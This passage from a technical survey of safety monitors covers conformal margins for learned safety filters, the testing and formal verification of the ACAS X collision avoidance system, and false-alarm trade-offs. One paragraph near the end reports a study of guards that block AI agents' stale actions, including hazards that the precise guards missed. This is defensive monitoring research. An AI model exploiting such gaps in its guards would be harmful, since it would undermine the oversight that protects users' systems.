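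They set the error level to 6% and tested each filter in 50 runs:

| Filter | Margin | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five together | – | 4% |

The filter with the largest margin had the most violations, although a larger margin should make a filter more cautious. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to the fallback. In training, the fallback took over only when the car was about to enter a state with a value of zero or less. With a margin of 2.37, it takes over much earlier, while the car is still far from the other vehicles, and it had little training in such situations. That explanation is plausible but untested. Network 2 may also just be worse, since its large margin shows that it overestimated safety more than the others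 did.

The differences between the better filters mean little, because even Network 3's one violation in 50 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 9%. The combination of all five networks did about as well as the best single network. It is still useful because nobody knows in advance which network will be the bad one.

The combined filter leaves the main controller in charge as long as at least one network's value is still positive after its margin is subtracted. This weakens the guarantee because the rule relies on the network with the highest remaining value, which may be the one whose margin is wrong. Each margin holds with a probability of 94%, but the probability that all five hold together is only guaranteed to be at least 70%.

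Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage, which tests the finished system. They run it from $N$ new random starts and count the $k$ runs that end in a violation. The probability that a run is safe follows the distribution $\text{Beta}(N-k,\ k+1)$, which is equivalent to the formula for tests with failures. If 2 of 50 runs fail, they can be 95% confident that at least 88% of runs are safe. This figure covers the value functions, margins, switching and fallbacks together, and it applies even though the corrected filter visits new states, but it holds only for the tested distribution of starting states. The tester has to repeat the runs after any change to the filter or the main controller.

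### Certifying small regions during operation

A margin that covers the worst errors anywhere is larger than necessary almost everywhere else. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with a rough certificate for the whole state space and extends it during operation wherever the system is. The test case is a simulated race with twelve variables, in which one drone has to overtake another before a gate without entering the air that the other pushes downwards.

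They calculate the rough certificate by simulating pairs of neighbouring starting states under the same commands and recording the largest distance between the two flights at each time step. They subtract a margin based on this distance from the predicted safety, and trust the learned controller only where the result is not negative. For the number of samples, they use a standard result of scenario optimisation,

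$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of unknowns to be chosen. With a risk $\varepsilon$ of 10%, a $\beta$ of 0.001 and one unknown, this comes to about 158. The formula is generous. With a single unknown, the zero-failure bound gives the same assurance with 66 samples.

If the drone is outside the certified region, the program tests a ball around the nearest point on the region's edge by simulating 158 random starts inside it. If one of them fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude that start and tries again with new samples. Once every start in a set succeeds, it lets the learned controller run anywhere in the ball. Elsewhere, a slower, model-based controller steers the drone back towards a certified region. From 500 random starts, this system overtook safely more often than any other controller in the comparison, including the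 learned one on its own.

The certificates are weak. A 10% risk is far too high for most uses, and Smith and colleagues chose it because it was the lowest their computing time allowed. By the same formula, lowering the risk to 0.1% would increase the number of samples required from 158 to about 15,800. Even with 158 samples, a complete decision took 126 milliseconds on average on a workstation with a fast graphics processor, while the drone needs a new command every 100 milliseconds. Shrinking the ball until a set of samples succeeds also resembles retesting a monitor until it passes, and Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. They also note that the 10% applies to states drawn from their sampling distribution, not to the states the drone meets in a race.

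### Adjusting the margin as conditions drift

All the margins so far stay fixed once the system is in use. Adaptive conformal inference changes them in response to errors, so it does not need new cases to resemble old ones. Huriot and colleagues apply it to learned value functions that work from camera images. At each step, the filter estimates how safe the next action is. One step later, it has a new image and calculates a better estimate. It records an error, $e_t = 1$, if the first estimate was too high by more than the margin, and $e_t = 0$ otherwise. It then updates the error level that determines the next margin:

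$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - e_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. In one experiment, Huriot and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Each error then lowers the level by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out if one step in five is an error.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. When the level falls to zero, the margin becomes infinite and no further error is possible, so the level can never drop below $-\lambda$. After $T$ steps, the average error rate is therefore at most

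$$\alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 + \lambda}{\lambda\, T}.$$

If the level starts at 0.2, this limit is 25% after 100 steps and 20.8% after 600. The argument requires no assumption about the data, so it holds if the weather changes, if the sensors degrade, and even if somebody chooses the conditions to mislead the filter.

However, the guarantee limits only the rate at which the value function disagrees with its own later estimate. If the network fails to detect an obstacle in two successive images, the two estimates agree and the filter records no error, even as the car drives into the obstacle. The limit is also an average over time. An error rate of 20 per cent over 600 steps allows 120 errors, which could all occur in a row during the only dangerous minute of the journey. The margin widens only after an error, which is too late if that error causes the crash. While the margin is infinite, the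 filter records no errors whatever the fallback does, so the guarantee doesn't cover the fallback's mistakes.

In the experiments, adaptation still helped. Huriot and colleagues trained one filter on a simulated car with constant speed and exact steering, then disturbed both. Over runs of about 600 steps, the car spent 17.8 steps below the safety threshold without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed margin and 2.4 with an adaptive one. In a harder task, a car had to reach as many goals as it could in 1,000 steps while avoiding obstacles:

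| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 50% target | 54 | 438 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filters cut unsafe steps by more than half compared with the fixed threshold, while using the fallback only slightly more. But a step counted as unsafe if the learned value function gave the state a negative value, so the network that controls the filter is also used to evaluate it. Real collisions could have fallen by more or by less. All three filters also prevented the car from reaching most of its goals, and the fallback was in control more than 40% of the time.

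## ACAS X: one collision avoidance system tested and verified

Researchers have applied simulation, automated search, theorem proving and neural network verification to ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. The system predicts whether an aircraft is about to collide with another and advises the pilot how to avoid the collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft carry today. The published studies are of prototypes, not all of the same one, but they are similar enough to compare what each method finds.

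### From rules to a table of scores

In both systems, a monitor selects the fallback manoeuvre, but the pilot has to fly it. The instruction to the pilot is called an advisory, for example "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and typically comes 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Evaluators count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

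TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extrapolates both aircraft's current velocities, and if the aircraft would pass too close too soon, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the weakest advisory in that direction that gives enough of it. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of 8 if one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of 62 if both do and both pilots obey. But as traffic grew, TCAS raised more unnecessary alerts, and engineers found it hard to predict how changing one rule would affect the rest.

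ACAS X uses a table of scores that a computer optimises in advance. In the version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, a state consists of the height difference, both vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close. The score of advisory $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $P$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. It accounts for pilots who respond slowly and for an intruder (the other aircraft) that accelerates at random. $R$ is a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The computer calculates the scores backwards from the moment of closest approach. In flight, the system averages the scores over the states consistent with its sensor readings, weighted by their probability. It then adds corrections, for example near the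 ground, and chooses the advisory with the highest score.

The penalties determine when the system gives no advisory. If the penalty were 10,000 points for a near-collision and one point for an advisory, an advisory would be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of a near-collision by more than 1 in 10,000. If waiting another second reduces safety only slightly, the system waits, because the conflict may resolve itself. The optimised table also gives no advisory in some states where a collision is imminent and neither climbing nor descending would prevent it.

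### Millions of simulated encounters

Lee and colleagues report simulations from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that compare ACAS Xa version 0.10.3 with TCAS version 7.1. The first row of the table shows results for encounters from a statistical model of air traffic, which researchers had fitted to radar recordings from across the United States.

| Measure | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|
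| Near-collision probability, first dataset | 5,956,128 | 2.179 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Near-collision probability, second dataset | 75,173,906 | 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Near-collision probability, third dataset | 100,000 | 4.106 × 10⁻² | 1.873 × 10⁻² |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 |
| Encounters where the aircraft cross in altitude | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 |
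| Advisories reversed | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 |

ACAS Xa had a lower near-collision probability in all three datasets and raised fewer than half as many alerts in a fourth. A designer can easily improve either number by worsening the other, so improving both is a strong result.

The probabilities are a poor guide to the risk of a flight because they apply to encounters that are already close, and the third dataset is about a hundred times as dangerous as the first. The improvement also depends on the dataset, ranging from 17% in the second to 54% in the third. Even with an average improvement of a fifth, ACAS X may do worse than TCAS in some encounters.

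Flight tests cannot estimate such small probabilities. Katz and colleagues describe two test campaigns with 279 scripted encounters in total. Even if 279 encounters had been drawn at random and none had led to a near-collision, they would be evidence only that the near-collision rate is below about 1%. The flights were useful for checking the simulator and getting pilots' opinions of the alerts. A later nine-month trial in ordinary operations led to changes in the early traffic warnings and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

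### The encounters that still go wrong

Lee and colleagues searched for the remaining near-collisions in an older prototype, run 13, using adaptive stress testing, the method described earlier for finding the most likely failures. In their simulator, every aircraft carried ACAS X and the sensors had no noise. The pilots obeyed the first advisory after exactly five seconds and later ones after three. The search controlled how the pilots flew before an advisory and continued to control their turns afterward.

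The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. These figures are not failure rates, because the starting positions were chosen to be dangerous and the search then chose pilot behaviour likely to lead to a near-collision. The other 82 two-aircraft encounters may be safe, or the search may have missed a near-collision.

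Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on the pilot's delay. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisory but before the pilot reacted. The aircraft that had been told to climb was now below the other, so it climbed towards it. ACAS X reversed the advisory too late. Other failures required a pilot to manoeuvre hard against the advisory before obeying it, which Lee and colleagues consider very rare in practice.

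The most instructive failures involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that specify which vertical direction the other aircraft should avoid. When three aircraft meet, each can receive contradictory messages from the other two. Normally only one does, and it stays level while the others go around it. In these failures, all three received contradictory messages and the same target climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it.

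#### Where the old system does better

Lee and colleagues also searched for near-collisions that occur with ACAS X but not with TCAS. This time they used run 15, version 0.10.3, as in the large simulations. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting situations, and 28 of these 27,000 paths contained such a near-collision. When they searched for near-collisions that occur with TCAS but not with ACAS X, they found 39.

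Several of the ten paths from one start may be variations of the same failure, so the number of starts is probably a better measure than the number of paths. The 28 paths came from 10 starts and the 39 from 22. Both counts favour ACAS X, in line with the simulations, but neither measures how much safer it is.

The individual cases are more useful to a designer. In one, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS alerted both pilots early enough, but ACAS X alerted them too late. ACAS X generally alerts late, which spares pilots many unnecessary advisories but leaves less time when vertical speeds are high. In another case, ACAS X advised two fast-converging aircraft to level off. They crossed in altitude before they could do so, and ACAS X then strengthened the advisory in the same direction, which brought them back together. With TCAS, which issued no advisory,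 the aircraft passed safely.

In a failure characteristic of TCAS, two aircraft approached head-on at the same height. Each advisory took effect only after they had crossed in altitude, so following it brought them closer together. They crossed three times before nearly colliding. ACAS X gave its advisories slightly earlier and did not change them.

### Comparing the table with a proof

Neither simulation nor search can cover every state in the table. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, covered them all for run 13, in cooperation with its developers. They first worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which obeying it prevents a near-collision. They proved these regions correct with the theorem prover KeYmaera, a predecessor of KeYmaera X. Then a program checked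 whether each point in the table lay inside the safe region for its advisory.

A simple case shows how such a region arises. Two aircraft fly head-on at the same height, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Jeannin and colleagues assume that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. At that minimum, the aircraft reaches the required climb rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It needs another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61 of the required 100 feet. The advisory is therefore safe if at least 5.6 seconds remain before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet.

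A delay makes the region much smaller. If the pilot flies level for three seconds before reacting, the time needed to get 100 feet above the intruder rises to 8.6 seconds. But in the model, the pilot can also accelerate downwards at a third of gravity during the delay, which raises the time to about 17 seconds.

The proof covers every speed and acceleration within the model, so checking a table point takes only arithmetic. That matters because the table has 648,591,384,375 points, one for each combination of 187 directions and 37 speeds of horizontal approach, 101 distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 height differences and 33 advisory states.

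| Result | Pilot reacts after 3 s | Pilot reacts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, or no advisory provably safe | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Counterexample | 2.3% | 2.4% |

A point is a counterexample if the table's advisory lies outside its safe region but another advisory would have been provably safe. With the three-second delay, there were 15,160,434,734 counterexamples.

The 97.7% includes points where no advisory is provably safe, such as the head-on encounter with 12 seconds left, so it is not the share of points at which ACAS X is safe. In that encounter, climbing fails the test because the pilot might first descend, and descending fails because the pilot might first climb. The faster pilot probably has slightly more counterexamples because a quick reaction makes an advisory provably safe at some points where none is for the slower pilot, so the table's choice at those points can now be wrong.

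The 2.3% figure is not a failure rate, because the comparison weights every point equally, no matter how rarely aircraft reach it. The table's points are also closer together at the more dangerous height differences, so those differences count for more in the figure.

#### False warnings and a real flaw

Many counterexamples would not lead to a near-collision in flight. The 2015 model assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, while the real system updates its advisory every second and would often correct itself. The model also assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above and that the intruder keeps its vertical speed. A turn could take the aircraft out of danger or make a supposedly safe point dangerous, so assuming straight flight can produce false counterexamples and also miss real failures.

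Assuming worst-case behaviour adds more false warnings. In one counterexample, the table gives no advisory while an intruder descends from 1,000 feet above. A near-collision occurs only if the pilot starts to climb for no reason during the next second, before an advisory to descend arrives. Even then, the aircraft come within 99.84 feet vertically and 484 feet horizontally, which only just meets the definition of a near-collision.

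Another counterexample exposed a real flaw. An aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet above it, which was descending at the same rate. They were 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they would pass each other after 22 seconds. By then the climbing aircraft would have been about 1,000 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory was not to climb, so the aircraft levelled off after gaining about 155 feet, and the intruder came down to within 67 feet of its height.

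The advisory had turned a safe crossing into a near-collision, even when the pilot reacted immediately. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem largely to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would be horizontally close. The developers were improving that estimate when the paper appeared.

#### Later proofs with fewer restrictions

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) removed one source of false warnings. Their extended regions accept an advisory that would not be safe forever, provided a later advisory can still prevent the near-collision. This suits mild advisories such as "do not climb", which often only gain time.

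*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also manoeuvre. The system issues an advisory, the pilot chooses an acceleration, and the intruder then chooses its own within a fixed limit. A proof must show that the pilot has a winning strategy, meaning choices that prevent a near-collision whatever the intruder does. The limit is needed because nobody can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft that is trying to collide.

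These theorems establish that a safe manoeuvre exists. To find out whether the score table recommends it, someone has to compare the table with the new regions, as Jeannin and colleagues did with the old ones.

### What each examination could see

The three examinations differ in both their versions and their assumptions:

| Examination | Version | Cases examined | How the aircraft fly |
|---|---|---|---|
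| Simulation | ACAS Xa 0.10.3 | up to 75 million encounters per dataset | as the encounter dataset prescribes |
| Stress testing | run 13 | 200 starting situations | they may turn and climb, and pilots obey after a fixed delay |
| Proof and comparison | run 13, score table only | all 649 billion table points | straight, apart from vertical responses by one aircraft |

Only the simulations measured how often near-collisions happen and how many alerts pilots receive. The simulations could have revealed the three-aircraft failure only if it was common enough to appear in a random sample.

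The search found that failure because it ran the complete software with several aircraft. The proof could not have found it, since its model contains a single intruder without a collision avoidance system. The comparison left out the corrections ACAS X uses to coordinate aircraft, but it examined every stored point of the table, so it could find a bad advisory in a state that neither random encounters nor 200 searches would reach. It also generated billions of cases that the developers could turn into simulation tests.

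### A neural network in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, also gives horizontal advisories, and its table was too large for aircraft computers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the horizontal table took up more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers had thinned it out by a factor of about 180. Current flight computers have around 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early prototype of the table, which reduced the storage needed by a factor of about a thousand. Each network has 6 layers of 50 neurons. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network is used.

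These networks became the first major test case for neural network verification. Reluplex, an early solver built for this purpose, proved ten properties of them, according to Christensen and colleagues. One property is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Researchers still use the networks as a benchmark, for instance in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026).

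But such properties concern a single output. An aircraft can turn when a property requires it to and still collide, because it turns too late or the next command turns it back. Proving safety therefore requires a closed-loop analysis.

#### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such an analysis under favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every command immediately, both aircraft keep their speed, and the intruder flies straight, so a failure cannot be blamed on sensor error, slow responses or unexpected manoeuvres.

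They changed the system in one respect. Before the network runs, a program rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can simply run it on each of them without analysing its weights. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small regions.
2. Calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, for each command that could have brought them there.
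3. Keep only those earlier states in which the network would really have given that command.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

If every region runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. The second step is exact because a turn at a constant rate acts on the positions and velocities as a matrix. If $S$ is a set of states and $A_c$ describes the motion during command $c$, the set one second earlier is

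$$P = e^{-A_c} S.$$

If the search reaches a starting state, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original network, without rounding. If no near-collision occurs in the replay, they make the grid finer and try again.

A coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 regions to check. The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the original network also failed in the replay.

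In one encounter, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft. The network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might solve this. More worryingly, in another encounter the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. In a third, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite extremes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

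#### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran then simulated random encounters under the same assumptions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for aircraft at the same height, and another 100 batches for aircraft whose height difference was changing.

| | Same height | Changing height difference |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per batch, on average | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest speed of own aircraft in a near-collision, simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
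| Highest speed of own aircraft in a near-collision, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

At the same height, one batch was enough to show that the network was unsafe. With changing heights, all 150 million encounters contained only about seven near-collisions, so a single batch had a 93% chance of containing none. From a batch with no near-collisions, a tester could have correctly concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 500,000 encounters fail, but not that the network never fails.

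The simulations were also a misleading guide to which speeds are dangerous. In the same-height failures, the aircraft was slow, at 133 feet per second on average, and the intruder was fast, at 998. The backward search found a failure with the aircraft flying at almost twice its highest speed in the simulated failures, so it would be wrong to conclude from the simulations that a faster aircraft is safe.

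#### A proof for a narrow range

Bak and Tran next looked for conditions in which they could prove safety. They succeeded for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed at 950 to 1,000 feet per second. In that range, the search found a near-collision at 964 feet per second when the aircraft used the original network.

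The proven range starts at about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof also applies only to the version with rounding, so engineers who wanted to rely on it would have to build the same rounding into the aircraft. The analysis checks for near-collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

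An earlier analysis of a simpler horizontal system took 227 processor hours with both speeds fixed. Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe at those speeds in 61 seconds, or at most about two processor hours on their server. The earlier method is slower but can account for sensor errors and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's method leaves out.

### ACAS X in 2025 and 2026

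ACAS X is much further along than these prototypes. RTCA, the US body that writes standards for aircraft equipment, accepted it as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Katz and colleagues list a published performance standard for ACAS Xa and an FAA order on how manufacturers should comply with it.

Airlines still fly with TCAS. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported in June that Europe has approved ACAS Xa but nobody has deployed it there. US rules require it only for entirely new aircraft types. A product manager at the manufacturer ACSS therefore expects it to enter service between 2035 and 2040. The company plans to certify ACAS Xu in 2027 and ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and other rotorcraft, around 2029.

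A collision that killed 67 people in January 2025 could shorten that timetable. An airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, below the height at which TCAS by design stops giving advisories, so the airliner's pilots got no instruction to climb or descend. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, wants ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. It also wants the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa can give advisories at lower heights, and has asked RTCA to finish the standard for ACAS Xr.

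Congress has not gone that far. The ALERT Act, a bill that the House passed in March 2026, would set up a committee to work out how to require ACAS Xa, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section*. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that House and Senate negotiators agreed in November on rules for ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. They were still negotiating the provisions for military aircraft.

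If ACAS Xa starts to give advisories at lower heights, evaluators will have new behaviour to examine. The 2015 comparison would be of little help, because it left out the corrections that ACAS X applies near the ground.

Research on compressing the table continues with two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes, one horizontal and one vertical. Christensen and colleagues combine a neural network with a small table of exceptions, called a safety net. They run the network on every point of the original table and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks the exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the table. The network and exceptions together were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for the horizontal system, and more than ten times smaller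 for the vertical one.

This removes the need to verify the network's weights, because the combination agrees with the original at every grid point by construction. But the full ACAS X tables are up to ten thousand times larger than these two, and agreement at the grid points doesn't cover the states between them. A safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the original table, such as advising a pilot to level off into an intruder's path.

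## Measuring and reducing unnecessary alarms

Dangerous decisions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor misses 1% of dangerous decisions and flags 1% of safe ones. Out of a million decisions, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100.

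Another way to see this is that an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by a fixed ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{safe})}.$$

Here the ratio is 0.99/0.01 = 99, which raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 101. Catching the last 1% of dangers would barely change these odds. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

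A slower second check on each alarm can reduce false alarms without a better monitor. If the second check also errs 1% of the time, independently of the monitor, it confirms 98 of the real alarms and 100 of the false ones. However, it adds one missed danger per hundred and takes extra time. If both use the same camera, their errors will probably coincide and the gain will be smaller.

### What false alarms do to safety

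People stop reacting to alarms once they find that 99 in 100 are false. Katz and colleagues note that needless alerts distract pilots and undermine their trust in the system. They add that TCAS, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners, is especially prone to such alerts around busy airports.

Unlike a person, an automatic fallback won't start ignoring frequent false alarms, but its manoeuvres carry risks. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. Suppose that in the example above every dangerous decision would lead to an accident unless the fallback took over. If one needless takeover in 100 caused an accident, the fallback would cause about as many accidents as it prevented.

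Designers sometimes deal with false alarms by switching off alerts where most of them occur. Doing this in TCAS contributed to the collision near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025. TCAS can issue a traffic advisory, which points out a nearby aircraft, or a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilot to climb or descend. It blocks resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent and below 1,100 feet in a climb. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), explains that designers replaced the original limits because aircraft waiting to take off triggered advisories in aircraft that were landing. Modern transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of these alerts could be filtered out, but nobody adjusted the limits.

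The airliner's pilots heard a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before the collision. It didn't give a direction. The pilots were busy landing, and their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. TCAS gave no instruction to climb or descend because they were below 900 feet. The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but was ineffective because of its activation criteria and altitude limits.

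MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each of several systems, varying the sensor errors. Allowing TCAS to issue resolution advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 65%. ACAS Xa, its successor, cut the risk by more than 90% with the same change. With its current limits, which match those of TCAS, ACAS Xa would have given a traffic advisory eight seconds earlier but no resolution advisory.

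These simulations all concern one encounter, so they don't show how many needless advisories the lower limits would cause in other encounters. There could be many, because aeroplanes and helicopters near Reagan airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. A monitor that raised an alarm each time would have raised about 15,000 in that period. ACAS Xa raised fewer than half as many alerts as TCAS in earlier simulations, and the NTSB thinks it may be able to cover lower altitudes while still reducing nuisance alerts.

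The NTSB also recommends making alerts more informative. Traffic advisories would include the other aircraft's direction, height and distance, and alerts to air traffic controllers would vary with the severity of the conflict. These changes would help people pick out the urgent alerts, though they wouldn't reduce the total number.

### Four measures of conservatism

The most direct measure is the share of the true safe set in which the monitor reports "safe". For the braking car at 20 m/s, the safe set begins at a gap of 50 m. If the tester considers gaps up to 200 m, a monitor that raises its alarm at 60 m reports "safe" in 140 of the 150 safe metres, or 93%. One that raises it at 55 m scores 97%. If the tester stops at 100 m, the same monitors score only 80% and 90%, so the figure means little without the range. The measure also requires the true safe set, which nobody can compute for most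 systems.

That small difference can greatly change how often a monitor intervenes. If the driver usually starts braking at 58 m, the monitor with the 60 m threshold interrupts every such approach and the other monitor interrupts none. Counting interventions per task reveals this, but measuring the share of the safe set does not.

The number of false alarms per hour is the measure closest to what an operator experiences. A monitor that checks a safe system ten times a second and wrongly reports a violation in 1% of checks produces 360 false verdicts an hour. If these verdicts occur in unbroken two-second runs, the operator gets 18 separate alarms, so testers should count alarms rather than verdicts.

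The last measure is how often the system completes its task with the monitor on. It includes effects the other measures omit, such as whether the system can recover from an interruption. All four measures need an accompanying count of missed alarms, because a monitor that never raises an alarm gets a perfect score on each.

### Where conservatism comes from

Worst-case assumptions about disturbances are often the largest source of unnecessary alarms. For the braking car, allowing for weak brakes moves the boundary from 50 m to 60 m, and allowing for a wet road moves it to 77 m. A car that can detect a wet road needs the 77 m boundary only when the road is wet. Switching boundaries takes hardly any computation, but it makes the safety argument depend on the detector. If the detector mistakes a wet road for a dry one, the monitor can miss alarms between 60 and 77 m.

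Over-approximation adds states that the system cannot reach. In the first section's example, shorter time steps cut the excess from 10 m to 1 m but took ten times the computation. The finer analysis is still sound, so it does not weaken the safety guarantee. Analysts can avoid much of the extra computation by refining only the states that the coarse analysis left unresolved, which in this example are the gaps between 50 and 60 m.

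A coarse abstraction treats different situations as the same, so the monitor has to treat all of them like the most dangerous one. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the effect on AI agents, language models that act through software tools. An agent might read that a data snapshot has passed validation and decide to publish it. Before it does, another program may add an audit note to the snapshot's record, which is harmless, or mark the validation as failed. A guard that checks only whether the record has changed blocks the agent in both cases. They compared three guards on a real database, using scripted actions:

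| The guard blocks if | Harmless changes blocked | Decisions completed safely | Unlisted hazards stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything in the tracked state has changed | 100% | 29.0% | 3 of 5 |
| the record has changed | 80% | 38.1% | 3 of 5 |
| a listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% | 0 of 5 |

Each guard faced 3,520 decisions, about 1,600 of which involved a hazard on the list, and none of the three allowed an unsafe action. The precise guard's rate of safe completion was about twice that of the guard that checks the record. However, it missed all five hazards that its conditions didn't mention, while the crude guards stopped three of them by accident. Adding a condition isn't always enough. For example, one hazard was deleting a file that another program had just started to use, and a guard that also checked for new users still failed in all 100 trials in which the two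 actions overlapped. Locking the record during the check fixed this and raised the median time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

Statistical margins are conservative because the worst cases set the margin for all the others. A tester can calibrate each region separately, so that a large margin in fog doesn't affect clear weather. At an error level of 1%, each region needs at least 99 calibration cases, so 100 regions need at least 9,900. The tester has to choose the regions before looking at the calibration results, or the guarantee no longer holds.

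The remaining source of unnecessary alarms is a model that leaves out later corrections. The early proofs for ACAS X assumed that pilots follow one advisory forever, which produced many false counterexamples. Similarly, if a fallback can only brake gently, at 2 m/s², the monitor must raise the alarm at 110 m. If the fallback can switch to 5 m/s² later, the monitor can wait until 50 m. But the analysis then has to cover the later choices. Choosing one of three commands each second gives about 3.5 billion sequences over 20 seconds. Working backwards from the end avoids listing them, but requires a value for every state. The proof also assumes that the later correction happens, so it no longer holds if the monitor fails before then.

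### Filters that learn what a person will do

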